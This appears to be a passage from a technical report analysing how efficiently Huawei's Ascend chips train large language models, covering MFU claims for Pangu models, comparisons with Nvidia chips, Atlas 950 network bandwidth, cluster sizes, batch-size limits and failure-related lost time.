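Each copy of Pangu Ultra processed 16 sequences of text per step, so the idle share was 7/23, or 30%. Huawei then gave each chip six thin slices from different depths of the model instead of one thick slice. Text then reached the last chip in a sixth of the time, and the idle share fell to 7/(7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8%. Huawei also balanced the work more evenly between chips and reached an MFU of about 43%.

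The formula also shows one reason MFU can fall as a cluster grows. If Huawei had used 16,384 chips with the same amount of text in each step, each copy of the model would have had only eight sequences to process per step. The idle share would have risen to 12.7%, reducing each chip's throughput by about 6%.

Further changes raised the MFU above 52%. Huawei split large matrix multiplications into pieces, so that a chip could send one result while calculating the next, and merged small operations to reduce memory access. Going from 43% to 52% is a gain of nine percentage points, or a 21% relative improvement, though Huawei called it a 9% relative improvement.

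### How Huawei tuned a mixture-of-experts model

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently because data must move between experts and some experts receive many more tokens than others. Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, which uses 39 billion of its 718 billion parameters for each token, is close to DeepSeek-V3 in size and has a similar design. Huawei's first attempt at training it reached an MFU of 18.9%, about half what DeepSeek got from its H800s.

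Huawei chose the shape of the model to suit the chip. It simulated about 10,000 possible shapes on the 910B and picked one with 61 layers, each 7,680 numbers wide. In the simulation, this model trained nearly 15% faster than a 66-layer one of the same width. Wide layers suit the 910B because they involve a lot of arithmetic relative to the data they move, and the chip's arithmetic is fast compared with its memory and links. The simulated time for a full pass forward and backward was 15.5 seconds, about 10% less than the 17.2 seconds it actually took.

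Huawei reduced traffic between machines with a two-stage exchange much like DeepSeek's. It spread each layer's 256 experts over four machines. Every token goes once to each of the other three machines, where the chips pass it to the right experts over faster links.

Like DeepSeek, Huawei had the chips calculate for one batch while exchanging tokens for another, and it reports that 95% of the communication overlaps with calculation this way. It did not use DeepSeek's DualPipe, which requires a second copy of the parameters that is hard to fit on a chip with 64 gigabytes of memory.

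Huawei also saved memory by discarding only the intermediate results that were large but quick to recompute, rather than those for entire layers. It moved some of the results that were slower to recompute to the CPU's memory until the chip needed them.

Huawei lists cumulative gains for four groups of changes, which imply these steps:

| Change | MFU, % | Gain over the previous step, % |
|---|---|---|
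| Baseline | 18.9 | |
| Selective recomputation and moving data to the host | 21.9 | 16 |
| Calculating during communication | 24.3 | 11 |
| Fewer delays from the host processor | 28.2 | 16 |
| Merging small operations | 30.0 | 6 |

The host, the ordinary processor that sends commands to the AI chips, often couldn't send them fast enough, so the chips sat idle. Fixing this delay gave the largest gain in percentage points. A faster chip or a faster network would not have fixed it.

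Huawei's software predicts which experts will be busy and moves them between chips so that no chip has too many busy ones. Huawei says this removes 80% to 90% of the imbalance between chips and raises MFU by 10% in relative terms. The list has no separate entry for this balancing.

### Checking the 30%

Huawei also reports how fast the tuned system trained, 1.46 million tokens per second, so it is possible to check the MFU independently.

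The check requires a more exact chip count than "6K", and 6,144 is almost certainly right. Huawei split the model into 16 groups of layers, and without thin slices, chips would have been idle 18.98% of the time. By the formula above, each copy of the model therefore processed 64 batches per step. Huawei used 128 chips for each copy, so 6,144 chips would hold 48 copies. With two sequences of 4,096 tokens in each batch, a step across all copies would cover 25.2 million tokens. At the measured 17.2 seconds per step, that is 1.46 million tokens per second, which matches the speed Huawei reports.

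By the six-FLOP rule, the run's throughput was:

*6 × (3.9 × 10¹⁰) × (1.46 × 10⁶) = 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s*

That is only 56 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The most common version of the 910B is rated at 320 trillion in BF16, which would make the MFU 17% rather than 30%.

The six-FLOP rule leaves out multi-token prediction, in which an extra layer learns to predict a token further ahead, and most of the arithmetic for attention. Huawei may have counted both. Multi-token prediction uses roughly another 1.9 billion parameters, counting a second use of the model's large output layer. The table adds both, assuming that the attention has the same internal dimensions as DeepSeek-V3's.

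| What the count includes | Billion FLOPs per token | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | MFU for a chip rated at 320 trillion, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six FLOPs per active parameter | 234 | 56 | 17 |
| Also attention to earlier tokens | 265 | 63 | 20 |
| Also multi-token prediction | 277 | 66 | 21 |
| Also attention to later tokens, which the model doesn't use | 308 | 73 | 23 |

Even the most generous of these counts gives an MFU well short of 30%. An MFU of 30% on that count would require a chip rated at 244 trillion FLOP/s, but the slowest known 910B is rated at 280 trillion.

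Time lost to faults can't explain the difference, because the token speed matches the time of a single uninterrupted step. Huawei may have included recomputed work in its count. Recomputing the whole forward pass would add a third to the count, raising the last row to 411 billion FLOPs per token and the MFU to about 31%. But MFU isn't supposed to include recomputation, and Huawei recomputed only selected operations. Huawei may also have calculated MFU with a lower peak speed than the published rating.

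The relative gain from tuning is more reliable than the 30% figure itself. Before tuning, about 4,096 chips processed 610,000 tokens per second, or 149 per chip. Tuning raised that to 238 per chip, a 60% gain that nearly matches the gain in Huawei's MFU figures. Huawei therefore apparently calculated MFU the same way both times.

Comparing token speeds avoids the problem. DeepSeek's H800s each processed 1,543 tokens per second while training V3, which has 37 billion active parameters. After adjusting for the slightly larger model trained on Huawei's chips, it took 6.2 910Bs to match one H800. The chips' rated BF16 speeds would suggest 3.1. Part of the gap comes from DeepSeek's use of FP8, which the 910B doesn't support.

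The discrepancy matters for the estimates by Cunningham and by Blablová and Rahman, which both assumed an MFU of 30%. If operations are counted as they were for DeepSeek's 39%, including attention to earlier tokens, Pangu Ultra MoE reached an MFU of only about 20%. Multiplying 30% by the 910B's usual rating would overstate the throughput of Pangu's run by about half.

### Why MFU figures may not be comparable

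He and colleagues give enough detail to show how much the counting method can affect MFU. They add up the arithmetic for every large operation in a model. For the 1-billion-parameter MiniCPM5, the total is 7.94 billion FLOPs per token, including 1.21 billion for attention and 1.45 billion for the extra layer used in multi-token prediction. Without them, the total would be 5.28 billion, and the MFU on two Ascends would be 31% instead of 46%, even though the chips would be training at the same speed.

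Whether attention is counted matters most for small models. Attention was 26% of the arithmetic in a model with 130 million parameters, compared with 6% in one with 8 billion. For Pangu Ultra, it adds only about 3.5% to the six-FLOP total at a sequence length of 4,096 tokens, so the model's 52% MFU doesn't depend much on this choice. That figure could still depend on the peak speed Huawei used. If the factor that inflated Pangu Ultra MoE's result also applied to the dense Pangu Ultra, the dense model's MFU would be about 36%.

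The choice of peak speed is especially confusing for the 910C because software treats each of its two logic dies as a separate device. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which describes a system for training on 910Cs, used a peak of about 353 trillion FLOP/s per die, or about 706 trillion for the whole chip. The chip's published rating is 780 to 800 trillion. An MFU of 40% calculated from the lower peak would be about 36% if calculated from the published rating.

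Developers also differ in which periods they measure. For example, *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes models for Turkish legal text, excludes the time spent saving and testing the model. An estimate that uses such a figure has to account separately for the share of time spent training.

A run's tokens per second, number of chips and active parameters are therefore a better basis for comparison than its MFU.

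### Post-training DeepSeek-V4 on the 910C

The best result for the 910C comes from outside Huawei. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. Although this was post-training, it used the chips in much the same way as pre-training does, because the model learned from existing text, without reinforcement learning, and all its parameters changed.

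The open-source recipe the institute started from reached an MFU of only 11.67%. The chips spent about half their working time on communication, mostly combining results from chips that shared a layer or worked on different texts, and passing data from one group of layers to the next. Exchanging tokens among experts took only 7.6% of the total time, which the institute credits to the fast links inside the CloudMatrix.

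The calculations were also inefficient. DeepSeek-V4 uses sparse attention, in which each token refers only to selected earlier tokens. This saves arithmetic but scatters the data the chip has to fetch. One part of the backward pass for sparse attention took 17% of all calculation time, but the chip's arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of that. In ordinary matrix multiplication, the chip's matrix units were busy at least 85% of the time. Huawei chose a shape for Pangu Ultra MoE that suited its chips, but the institute had to use DeepSeek's model as it was.

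The institute made three kinds of changes:

1. It divided the attention layers among two chips instead of four and left each expert whole, so the chips had fewer partial results to combine.
2. It moved some of the training data that the chips rarely need, such as running averages of past corrections, to the host's memory. The next portion loads while the chip is updating the current one.
3. It built an AI agent, AuraKernel, to rewrite the slowest operations for the 910C, and it merged many of the small ones. A single training step had included more than 200,000 separate operations.

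Together these raised the MFU to 34.22%, or 2.93 times the baseline. The institute decided against using a version of DeepSeek's DualPipe because its chips were already using up to 54.6 of the 64 gigabytes of memory on each die.

The size of the improvement is good evidence that software, rather than the chip, caused most of the initial loss. The absolute figure of 34.22% is less certain, partly because the model uses sparse attention, and counting the tokens it skips would give a higher MFU for the same run. Reaching this level also took a specialized team, so developers who use the standard recipe may get much less from the same chips.

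### Ascend and Nvidia chips on similar models

He and colleagues made the fairest comparison, because they trained the same model on both makers' chips and aimed to use the same count of FLOPs. With each chip's standard software, the 1-billion-parameter model reached an MFU of 48.5% on two H100s and 40.2% on two Ascend 910s. They then had AI agents write a new training program for each chip from scratch, which raised MFU to 50.8% on the H100s and 46.4% on the Ascends.

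In this test, the Ascend's MFU was 83% of the H100's with standard software and 91% with custom software. Custom software raised the Ascend's MFU by a larger proportion than the H100's, which suggests that the Ascend's standard software is less mature. If these Ascends had the usual 910B rating of 320 trillion FLOP/s, one H100 did as much training as 3.7 of them with standard software and 3.4 with custom software.

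However, two chips are too few to test a network. With 32 Ascends, the standard software reached 33.6%, a sixth less than with two. The tests may also have differed in other ways, but a decline would be expected if communication took up more of the time.

Mixture-of-experts models also get a low MFU on Nvidia's chips. He and colleagues trained one with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on eight H100s and reached 23.5% with standard software and 27.6% with the new program. For a model with a similar number of active parameters, *HyperParallel-FSDP* reports 21,593 tokens per second on 16 Ascend dies, which works out to an MFU of about 9% with attention included. That test was meant to compare two ways of running the software, so it probably understates what the chips can do.

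Other runs on H100s vary as widely as those on Ascends. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data for safety, reports an MFU of 56% on 128 H100s. *Mecellem Models* reports only 19% to 21% for models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. A low MFU therefore doesn't by itself mean that a chip is bad. The best comparison for large mixture-of-experts models is between DeepSeek-V3 on H800s and Pangu Ultra MoE on 910Bs, in which the 910B's MFU was about half the H800's.

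### What a 910C is worth in training

The 910C would have to be remarkably inefficient to be worse than Nvidia's H20 for training, though some comparisons of Chinese and Nvidia chips rank it slightly lower. At an MFU of 30%, the 910C would deliver at least 234 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, while an H20 would deliver at most 148 trillion even at an MFU of 100%. Compared with an H20 at a realistic MFU of 50%, the 910C would be slower only if its own MFU were below 9.5%.

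The table compares the 910C with the H20 and H800 under four assumptions. It uses a BF16 rating of 780 trillion FLOP/s for the 910C. The second row assumes a 910C, which has two dies, trains twice as fast as the 910Bs in Huawei's run. The last column compares the chips using the same count of FLOPs as far as possible.

| Assumption about the 910C | Trillion FLOP/s | H20s at 50% MFU needed to match it | Fraction of one of DeepSeek's H800s |
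|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source recipe for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MFU of 11.67% | 91 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Twice the 910B's speed on Pangu Ultra MoE | 111 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| MFU of 30% | 234 | 3.2 | 0.61 |
| Tuned system for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MFU of 34.22% | 267 | 3.6 | 0.69 |

The 910C is ahead of the H20 in every row, though in the first two an H20 could catch up by training in FP8, where it would deliver 118 trillion FLOP/s at 40% of its rated speed. So the claim could be true if a 910C with untuned software is compared with an H20 with excellent software, but it isn't true of the two chips in general.

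McGuire cites a figure from DeepSeek that the 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance, but that figure circulated in early 2025 as an inference result. Inference depends heavily on memory bandwidth, where the 910C has 96% of what the H100 has, so the chip compares better on inference than on training. DeepSeek's test is not evidence that a 910C delivers 60% in training, although one with an MFU of 30% would happen to deliver about 61% as much training as one of DeepSeek's H800s.

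A reasonable estimate for large mixture-of-experts models is that each 910C delivers 0.3 to 0.7 times the throughput of an H800 while training is running. The low end comes from Huawei's own token speeds on the older 910B, and the high end from a well-tuned system on the 910C. A 910C's rated speed is 0.8 times an H800's if both train in BF16. Moving from the standard recipe to the institute's tuned system raises throughput as much as nearly tripling the number of chips.

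## Links between chips and the size of clusters

Even with good software, a chip has to wait if sending data over its link takes longer than the arithmetic. Whether this happens depends on the model and on the speeds of the chip and the link.

### What has to cross the network

This example uses a mixture-of-experts model with 700 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, which is close in size to DeepSeek-V3 and Pangu Ultra MoE. It has 60 layers, each 7,000 numbers wide, and every token goes to eight experts per layer. Each number takes two bytes in transit, and each chip calculates at 300 trillion FLOP/s when it has data to work on.

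Most of this model's traffic is token data moving to and from experts. Each token's data takes up 14 kilobytes per layer. Eight copies go out to the experts and eight results come back, for a total of 224 kilobytes. The forward pass through a layer takes 1.33 billion FLOPs per token, or about 6,000 FLOPs for every byte sent. A chip running at 300 trillion FLOP/s therefore needs a link of about 50 gigabytes per second. The backward pass needs half that speed because it has twice the arithmetic and the same traffic.

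This roughly fits DeepSeek's experience with V3, where communication over links of 50 gigabytes per second took about as long as the arithmetic.

Two other kinds of traffic are lighter. If the developer splits the layers into 16 consecutive groups, each token's 14 kilobytes also pass from one group to the next, which needs less than 1 gigabyte per second. The corrections to the parameters, called gradients, cross the network only once per step. If each copy of the model occupies 128 chips, a chip holds about 5.5 billion parameters. To add its gradients to those from the other copies and share the total, it sends about 22 gigabytes, which takes 0.44 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second.

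Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several chips, can need far more bandwidth. For the dense layer in the earlier H800 example, eight chips calculating at 300 trillion FLOP/s would each need about 58 gigabytes per second. If 64 chips shared the layer, each would do an eighth as much arithmetic but send slightly more data, so it would need about 520 gigabytes per second.

*UB-Mesh* (Heng Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Huawei's newest network and breaks down the traffic for an in-house mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters. Tensor parallelism produced 53% of the traffic, and splitting long texts across chips produced another 44%. Sending tokens to experts accounted for about 1.5%, and exchanging gradients for about 1.3%. Because nearly all the traffic stayed among nearby chips, Huawei designed the network with fast links for short distances and slower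 ones for long distances.

Those percentages depend on how Huawei divided its model across chips. DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, so expert traffic mattered much more. This traffic may have to travel far, because a token's expert may be on a distant chip.

### Three fast networks

The CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's NVL72 both let every chip in the scale-up domain send to any other at full speed, even when all are sending at once. In Huawei's much larger Atlas 950, the chips share much of the network.

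The table applies the expert-traffic calculation to all three, assuming that each chip calculates at half its BF16 rating.

| System | Largest domain, chips | Link speed needed, GB/s | Link speed per chip, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 66 | 400 |
| NVL72, Blackwell | 72 | 210 | 900 |
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 planned | 41 | 840, into a shared network |

Inside its domain, each of the first two systems has at least four times the speed this model needs. But according to Epoch AI, an NVL72 chip can send only 100 gigabytes per second to other racks, less than half of what the model would need. Developers therefore have to keep most expert traffic among 72 chips, whereas on a CloudMatrix they can spread the experts over 384. The larger domain gives Huawei an advantage. This is consistent with the Shenzhen institute's finding that expert traffic took only 7.6% of the time when the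 institute trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a CloudMatrix.

Nvidia's Rubin generation doubles the link speed between chips to 1.8 terabytes per second while keeping 72 chips per rack. Epoch AI expects a 576-chip version in 2028.

### The three levels of the Atlas 950

The Atlas 950 has a hierarchy of 64, 1,024 and 8,192 chips:

1. A rack holds eight boards of eight chips. Each chip has direct links to the seven others on its board and to seven more, one on each of the other boards. It reaches the remaining 49 by way of another chip.
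2. Sixteen racks in a four-by-four grid form a pod of 1,024 chips. Each rack has direct links to the three others in its row and the three others in its column.
3. Eight pods form the full SuperPoD of 8,192 chips. Traffic between pods passes through a further layer of switches.

Huawei's product page lists each chip's injected bandwidth, which is how much data it can put into this network, as 1.68 terabytes per second counting both directions, or 840 gigabytes per second each way. Xu had promised about 1,000. Injected bandwidth is a poor guide to how quickly data crosses the network when all the chips are sending at once.

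The lane counts in the UB-Mesh paper allow an estimate of the bandwidth left at each level. Each chip has 72 lanes, the parallel channels that make up its links, and by default only 16 of them lead out of the rack. If the product follows the paper and all lanes are equally fast, those 16 lanes carry about 190 gigabytes per second. The rack's 64 chips together have 1,024 outgoing lanes. Its six direct links to other racks use 128 lanes each, or 768 in total. The remaining 256 lanes connect to the switches between pods, which gives each chip four lanes, or about 47 gigabytes per second.

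Traffic that travels by way of another chip or rack also uses two links instead of one. Suppose every chip sends the same amount to every other chip, as roughly happens when a developer spreads experts evenly. The highest rate each chip can keep up then depends on how many chips take part:

| Chips exchanging data evenly | Highest rate per chip, GB/s each way |
|---|---|
| 64, in one rack | about 370 |
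| 1,024, in one pod | about 90 |
| 8,192, in eight pods | about 53 |

The middle figure could be higher because racks can also use capacity from the switches above them, but the guaranteed rate across the full machine is still about a sixteenth of the injection rate.

The example model needs 41 gigabytes per second, so its traffic would just fit even if the developer spread the model's experts over all 8,192 chips. In FP8, the chips could calculate almost twice as fast and would need up to 77 gigabytes per second, which would not fit.

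A developer would have little reason to spread the experts across pods. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 11 terabytes for this model. A pod of 1,024 chips has 98 terabytes, so several copies of the model would fit inside one pod, and only gradients would have to cross between pods. At 47 gigabytes per second, the links between pods would carry gradients about as well as the ordinary cluster network that DeepSeek used. Joining eight pods into one SuperPoD would therefore add little to pre-training at today's model sizes. It would matter more for models several times larger, or for very long texts.

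A network in which speed depends on distance can still support frontier training. Epoch AI notes that Google connects 9,216 of its own chips, called TPUs, in a grid where communication also depends on each chip's position. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, though it has had years to adapt its software to them.

### Huawei's evidence for its design

Liao and colleagues report that training speed grows almost in proportion to the number of chips. Their measure, linearity, is the speed per chip in a large cluster divided by the speed per chip in a small one. For all four models they tested, linearity stayed above 100% as the cluster grew to 32 times its starting size. At 64 times, or about 64,000 chips for the two largest models, it was above 95%.

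A linearity above 100% means that each chip worked faster in the larger cluster. Liao and colleagues explain that more chips gave them more ways to divide the model, some of which were more efficient. This also means that the small clusters ran less efficiently than they could have, which made the large ones look better.

The results come from Huawei's own simulator, which the team checked against prototype hardware; nobody trained a model on 64,000 chips. The simulated mixture-of-experts models had only 16 or 32 experts per layer, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3. In the simulation, doubling the lanes between racks from 8 to 16 per chip made training only 0.44% faster on texts of ordinary length. That is plausible for a model with little expert traffic but may not hold for one like V3. The paper also doesn't report whether the number of tokens in each step grew with the cluster, which greatly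 affects how well a run scales.

Liao and colleagues' comparison with a conventional network is more convincing because it relies less on the simulator. A conventional design uses several layers of switches to connect every chip to every other at full speed. Huawei's cheaper design came within 7% of the conventional design's training speed and cut the network's share of the system's cost from 67% to 20%. Giving up a few percent of chip speed makes sense for a company short of good chips if the savings pay for more chips and more are available to buy.

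The product differs from the paper's design in at least one important way, which is how its racks are connected. The paper's design uses electrical cables between the racks within a pod, and much of the claimed saving comes from avoiding optical parts. The machine that Huawei displayed in July 2026 uses optical switches between its racks, according to 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*. The paper's cost and reliability figures and the estimates in the table above may therefore not apply to it.

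Huawei could settle much of this by publishing pairwise and bisection bandwidth, but Epoch AI points out that it publishes neither. Pairwise bandwidth is the speed at which one chip can send data to another at each distance. Bisection bandwidth is the total rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other half. In an NVL72, bisection bandwidth is at least as high as the combined injected bandwidth of the chips in one half. By the lane count above, the full Atlas 950 would manage about one eighteenth of that.

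### What has shipped

Huawei has begun selling the Atlas 950, but its product page offers versions with 64 or 1,024 chips, smaller than the 8,192-chip version Xu promised for the fourth quarter of 2026. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported in September that some Ascend 950 systems were already in commercial use and that Huawei's cloud service would run on a 1,024-chip cluster. The service opened in China on September 30 and abroad on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). By early December, there was no public report of Huawei delivering an 8,192-chip system.

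The chips are also slightly weaker than planned. The specifications for a 64-chip cabinet work out to 919 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 and 96 gigabytes of memory per chip, rather than the planned 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and 144 gigabytes.

Huawei may have less need for the largest version now. The 4,096-chip system it presented in September uses the newer Ascend 960. TechNode gives the system's FP8 speed as 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the same as Xu promised for 8,192 Ascend 950s. The network is easier to build with half as many chips to connect.

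### How large the clusters are

A large training run can use many scale-up domains. Xu also announced a "SuperCluster" of 64 Atlas 950s, with more than 520,000 chips in total, for the end of 2026. Huawei probably can't make enough chips for it in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that year, including those that depend on smuggled memory, and Huawei will have to divide them among its customers.

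The largest Huawei site that outsiders have studied closely is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts for computing equipment. Cottier and Bye calculate that this is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which would put Colossus 2 at more than a million H100-equivalents.

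Huawei doesn't publish these figures, so Epoch AI worked them out in several steps:

1. Satellite images show when each building is finished and whether it is running. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan on a cooling tower leaves a colored smear. Water vapor above the towers and cars parked outside are further signs.
2. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power a building can handle.
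3. Company disclosures and the dates when chips became available suggest which chips are inside, in this case mostly Ascend 910Cs.
4. Dividing the power by the amount each chip needs gives the number of chips, which Epoch AI converts to H100-equivalents. It also allows for empty space, since local reports say that only about 76% of the area's racks are occupied.

A rough check gives a number close to Cottier and Bye's estimate of 113,000 Ascends of both kinds. A CloudMatrix draws 559 kilowatts for 384 chips, or 1.46 kilowatts per chip, so 170 megawatts would run about 117,000 910Cs. The agreement confirms only the last step, converting power into a number of chips. If the cooling equipment is larger than the chips need, both numbers are too high.

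The site grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI expects another building to bring it to 104,000 in December 2026.

Satellite images can't show how Huawei has connected the chips. The site's three operating buildings stand in two separate zones, and the largest has about 40,000 H100-equivalents, half the site's total of 81,000. Fast optical links could join the buildings into one cluster, but a cloud provider that rents chips to many customers may not have built such links. The total is therefore best treated as an upper limit on what one training run at the site could have used in late 2026.

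### Why scattered chips don't add up

China has many data centers but few giant ones. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large and very large data centers in 2023, most of them presumably built for ordinary computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists AI supercomputers worldwide and counts chips as one system only if they are on the same campus. China had about 15% of the total performance on that list in March 2025, but this share is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run.

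Long distances between chips rule out some ways of dividing a model among them, but not others. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through optical fiber. If a model's experts were split between two sites that far apart, each batch of text would cross the distance four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. With 60 layers, that adds 2.4 seconds of travel time per batch, and a step can contain dozens of batches. More bandwidth would not reduce this delay, so experts, and chips that share a layer, have to stay close together.

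Gradients are much easier to send between sites. Each site can hold complete copies of the model, train on its own text and exchange gradients once per step. For the example model, each site would send 1.4 terabytes per step. Suppose two sites have 10,000 chips each and a step covers 63 million tokens, the number that DeepSeek's reported speed and step time imply for V3. The arithmetic for each step takes 2.5 seconds, so the line between the sites would have to carry about 560 gigabytes per second to send the gradients in that time. Modern optical fiber can carry that much, 4.5 terabits per second, but the developer would need a line reserved for the run.

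Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centers. It kept each copy of the model inside one group of TPUs and exchanged gradients between groups. Google owns the chips, the sites and the network that joins them, so the result doesn't show that several companies could do the same together.

Another approach, called DiLoCo, needs far less bandwidth because each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. If they do this every 100 steps, the line in the example needs only 5.6 gigabytes per second. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from each token. In the first published tests, which used small models, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026)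 adapts the method to cope better with failures. No leading Chinese developer is known to have trained a large model this way.

China's Future Network Test Facility, which opened in December 2025 and links 40 cities over 2,000 kilometers, might be useful for training across distant data centers. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from a company in the data center business, repeats a claim that the network reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. That is believable for exchanging gradients or running many separate jobs, but not for a model whose experts are in different cities, because data would take too long to travel between them. A result for one named model, with its size and speed in tokens per second, would be much better evidence.

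Combining chips owned by different companies is harder than combining chips in distant data centers. To train a model across two companies' data centers, both would have to reserve thousands of chips for the same months, and one would have to store a copy of the other's most valuable model. Renting chips avoids some of these problems, and a government could force companies to cooperate. Until companies pool their chips in some such way, China's total chip supply shows how much training its developers can do across many separate runs.

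### How the batch size limits a run

Even a single owner can't keep adding chips indefinitely, because each training step processes a limited number of tokens, called the batch size. The table shows how adding chips affects training of the example model with a batch size of 63 million tokens and links of 50 gigabytes per second.

| Chips | Arithmetic per step, seconds | Gradient exchange, seconds | Time lost if nothing overlaps, % |
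|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 25 | 0.44 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 0.44 | 8 |
| 50,000 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 30 |
| 115,000 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 50 |

Software can overlap only part of the exchange with arithmetic, because the gradients aren't complete until the last texts in the step are passing backward through the model. Idle time between groups of layers also grows. At 50,000 chips, each copy of the model gets only about 39 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step. With 16 groups of layers, the formula from Huawei's Pangu run gives an idle share of 28%, before any techniques to reduce it.

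Larger batches help only up to a point, because each step's correction is an average over all the tokens in the batch. While that average is still rough, doubling the tokens per step halves the number of steps needed. Once it is accurate, enlarging the batch further increases the total number of tokens the run needs to reach the same quality.

Under a common approximation, the total tokens a training run needs are proportional to 1 + *B*/*B*\*, where *B* is the batch size and *B*\* is the "critical" batch size, at which the run needs twice the minimum number of tokens. If the critical size is 100 million tokens and a developer triples its chips and raises the batch size from 63 million tokens to 189 million, the factor rises from 1.63 to 2.89. The run then needs 77% more tokens, so three times as many chips finish it only 1.7 times as fast. The critical size varies between models and usually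 grows during training, so developers have to measure it.

This limit counts against ChinaTalk's claim as well as Huang's. The limit depends mostly on the cluster's total arithmetic per second. A cluster of weak chips that matches a cluster of strong ones in total speed can use the same batch size and needs no extra tokens. The weak chips do need links fast enough for their smaller share of each step. Huang's advice to "gang up more chips" therefore works well for matching a given speed, but much less well for training ever larger models in the same time.

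China's largest known runs are probably still below the point where batch size becomes a serious problem. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates that moving data begins to reduce utilization substantially in three-month runs of about 10²⁸ FLOPs, roughly 400 times Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3. The 10²⁸ figure is for Nvidia chips. The limit would be lower with slower chips, but probably still well above Kimi K3's training run. Meituan's cluster of more than 50,000 chips is large enough that a developer has to be careful in choosing the batch size and how to divide the model.

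### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most useful test would be to train the same mixture-of-experts model, with hundreds of experts per layer, on about 1,000, 8,000 and 64,000 Ascend chips and report tokens per second at each size. The developer would run the test once with a fixed batch size and once with a batch that grows with the cluster. If speed per chip falls sharply even when the batch grows, the network is the cause. If it falls sharply only when the batch is fixed, Nvidia's chips would have much the same limit.

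Speed per chip at 64,000 Ascends would bear on the argument between Huang and ChinaTalk. If it stayed above 80% of the speed at 1,000, links would be a minor reason to discount China's fleet, and the supply of chips would matter far more. If it fell below half of the speed at 1,000, most of the added chips would be wasted, as ChinaTalk predicts. The developer would also have to report how good the model was after a given number of tokens, since a very large batch can keep every chip busy while teaching the model less per token.

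The equivalent test for scattered chips is to train the same model at one site and then across two, with the same total number of chips. For Horinger, the missing figure is the number of chips in the largest single job that Huawei or a customer has run there.

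## Software, failures and lost time

In ordinary training, all the chips in a cluster work through each step together. When one chip, cable or program fails, the others wait until operators replace the faulty machine and reload the last saved copy of the model. The amount of productive time left depends on how often the cluster stops and how fast its software recovers.

### Why larger clusters stop more often

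Suppose each machine fails independently, on average *r* times a day. A cluster of *N* machines then stops *N* × *r* times a day, so the average time between interruptions is:

*24 hours / (N × r)*

With ten times as many machines, that time falls to a tenth.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a measured value for *r*. A Meta training job on about 32,000 Nvidia chips had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 machines. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips with eight in each machine would stop every 8.3 hours.

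As in the earlier example, each interruption costs the restart time plus, on average, half the interval between saves. Saving also takes time. If the operators save every *T* minutes, each save pauses training for *s* minutes, a restart takes *R* minutes and interruptions come every *M* minutes, then productive time is about:

*(1 − s/(T + s)) × (1 − (T/2 + R)/M)*

Developers typically save every 30 minutes, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that restarts with 10,000 chips often take more than 10 minutes, and that a conventional save paused training of a large model for about 13 seconds. The table uses a restart time of 10 minutes and a pause of 13 seconds. The last two columns use the best saving interval for each cluster, which is roughly the square root of 2 × *s* × *M*.

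| Chips | Time between interruptions | Interruptions in 90 days | Productive time, saving every 30 minutes, % | Productive time, best saving interval, % | Same, with three times as many interruptions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83 hours | 26 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 hours | 260 | 94 | 95 | 89 |
| 50,000 | 1.7 hours | 1,290 | 75 | 84 | 61 |

So 50,000 chips as reliable as Meta's would be productive about 84% of the time and do the work of 42,000 chips that never stop. If they failed three times as often, they would do the work of about 30,000. (The formula slightly overstates the loss when interruptions are this frequent.)

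A failure rate three times the one Meta measured on 32,000 chips is realistic. At Meta's rate, 100,000 chips would stop every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at that size. Restarts also take longer on larger clusters. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. With training stopped for 10 of every 18 minutes, only 44% of the time was productive.

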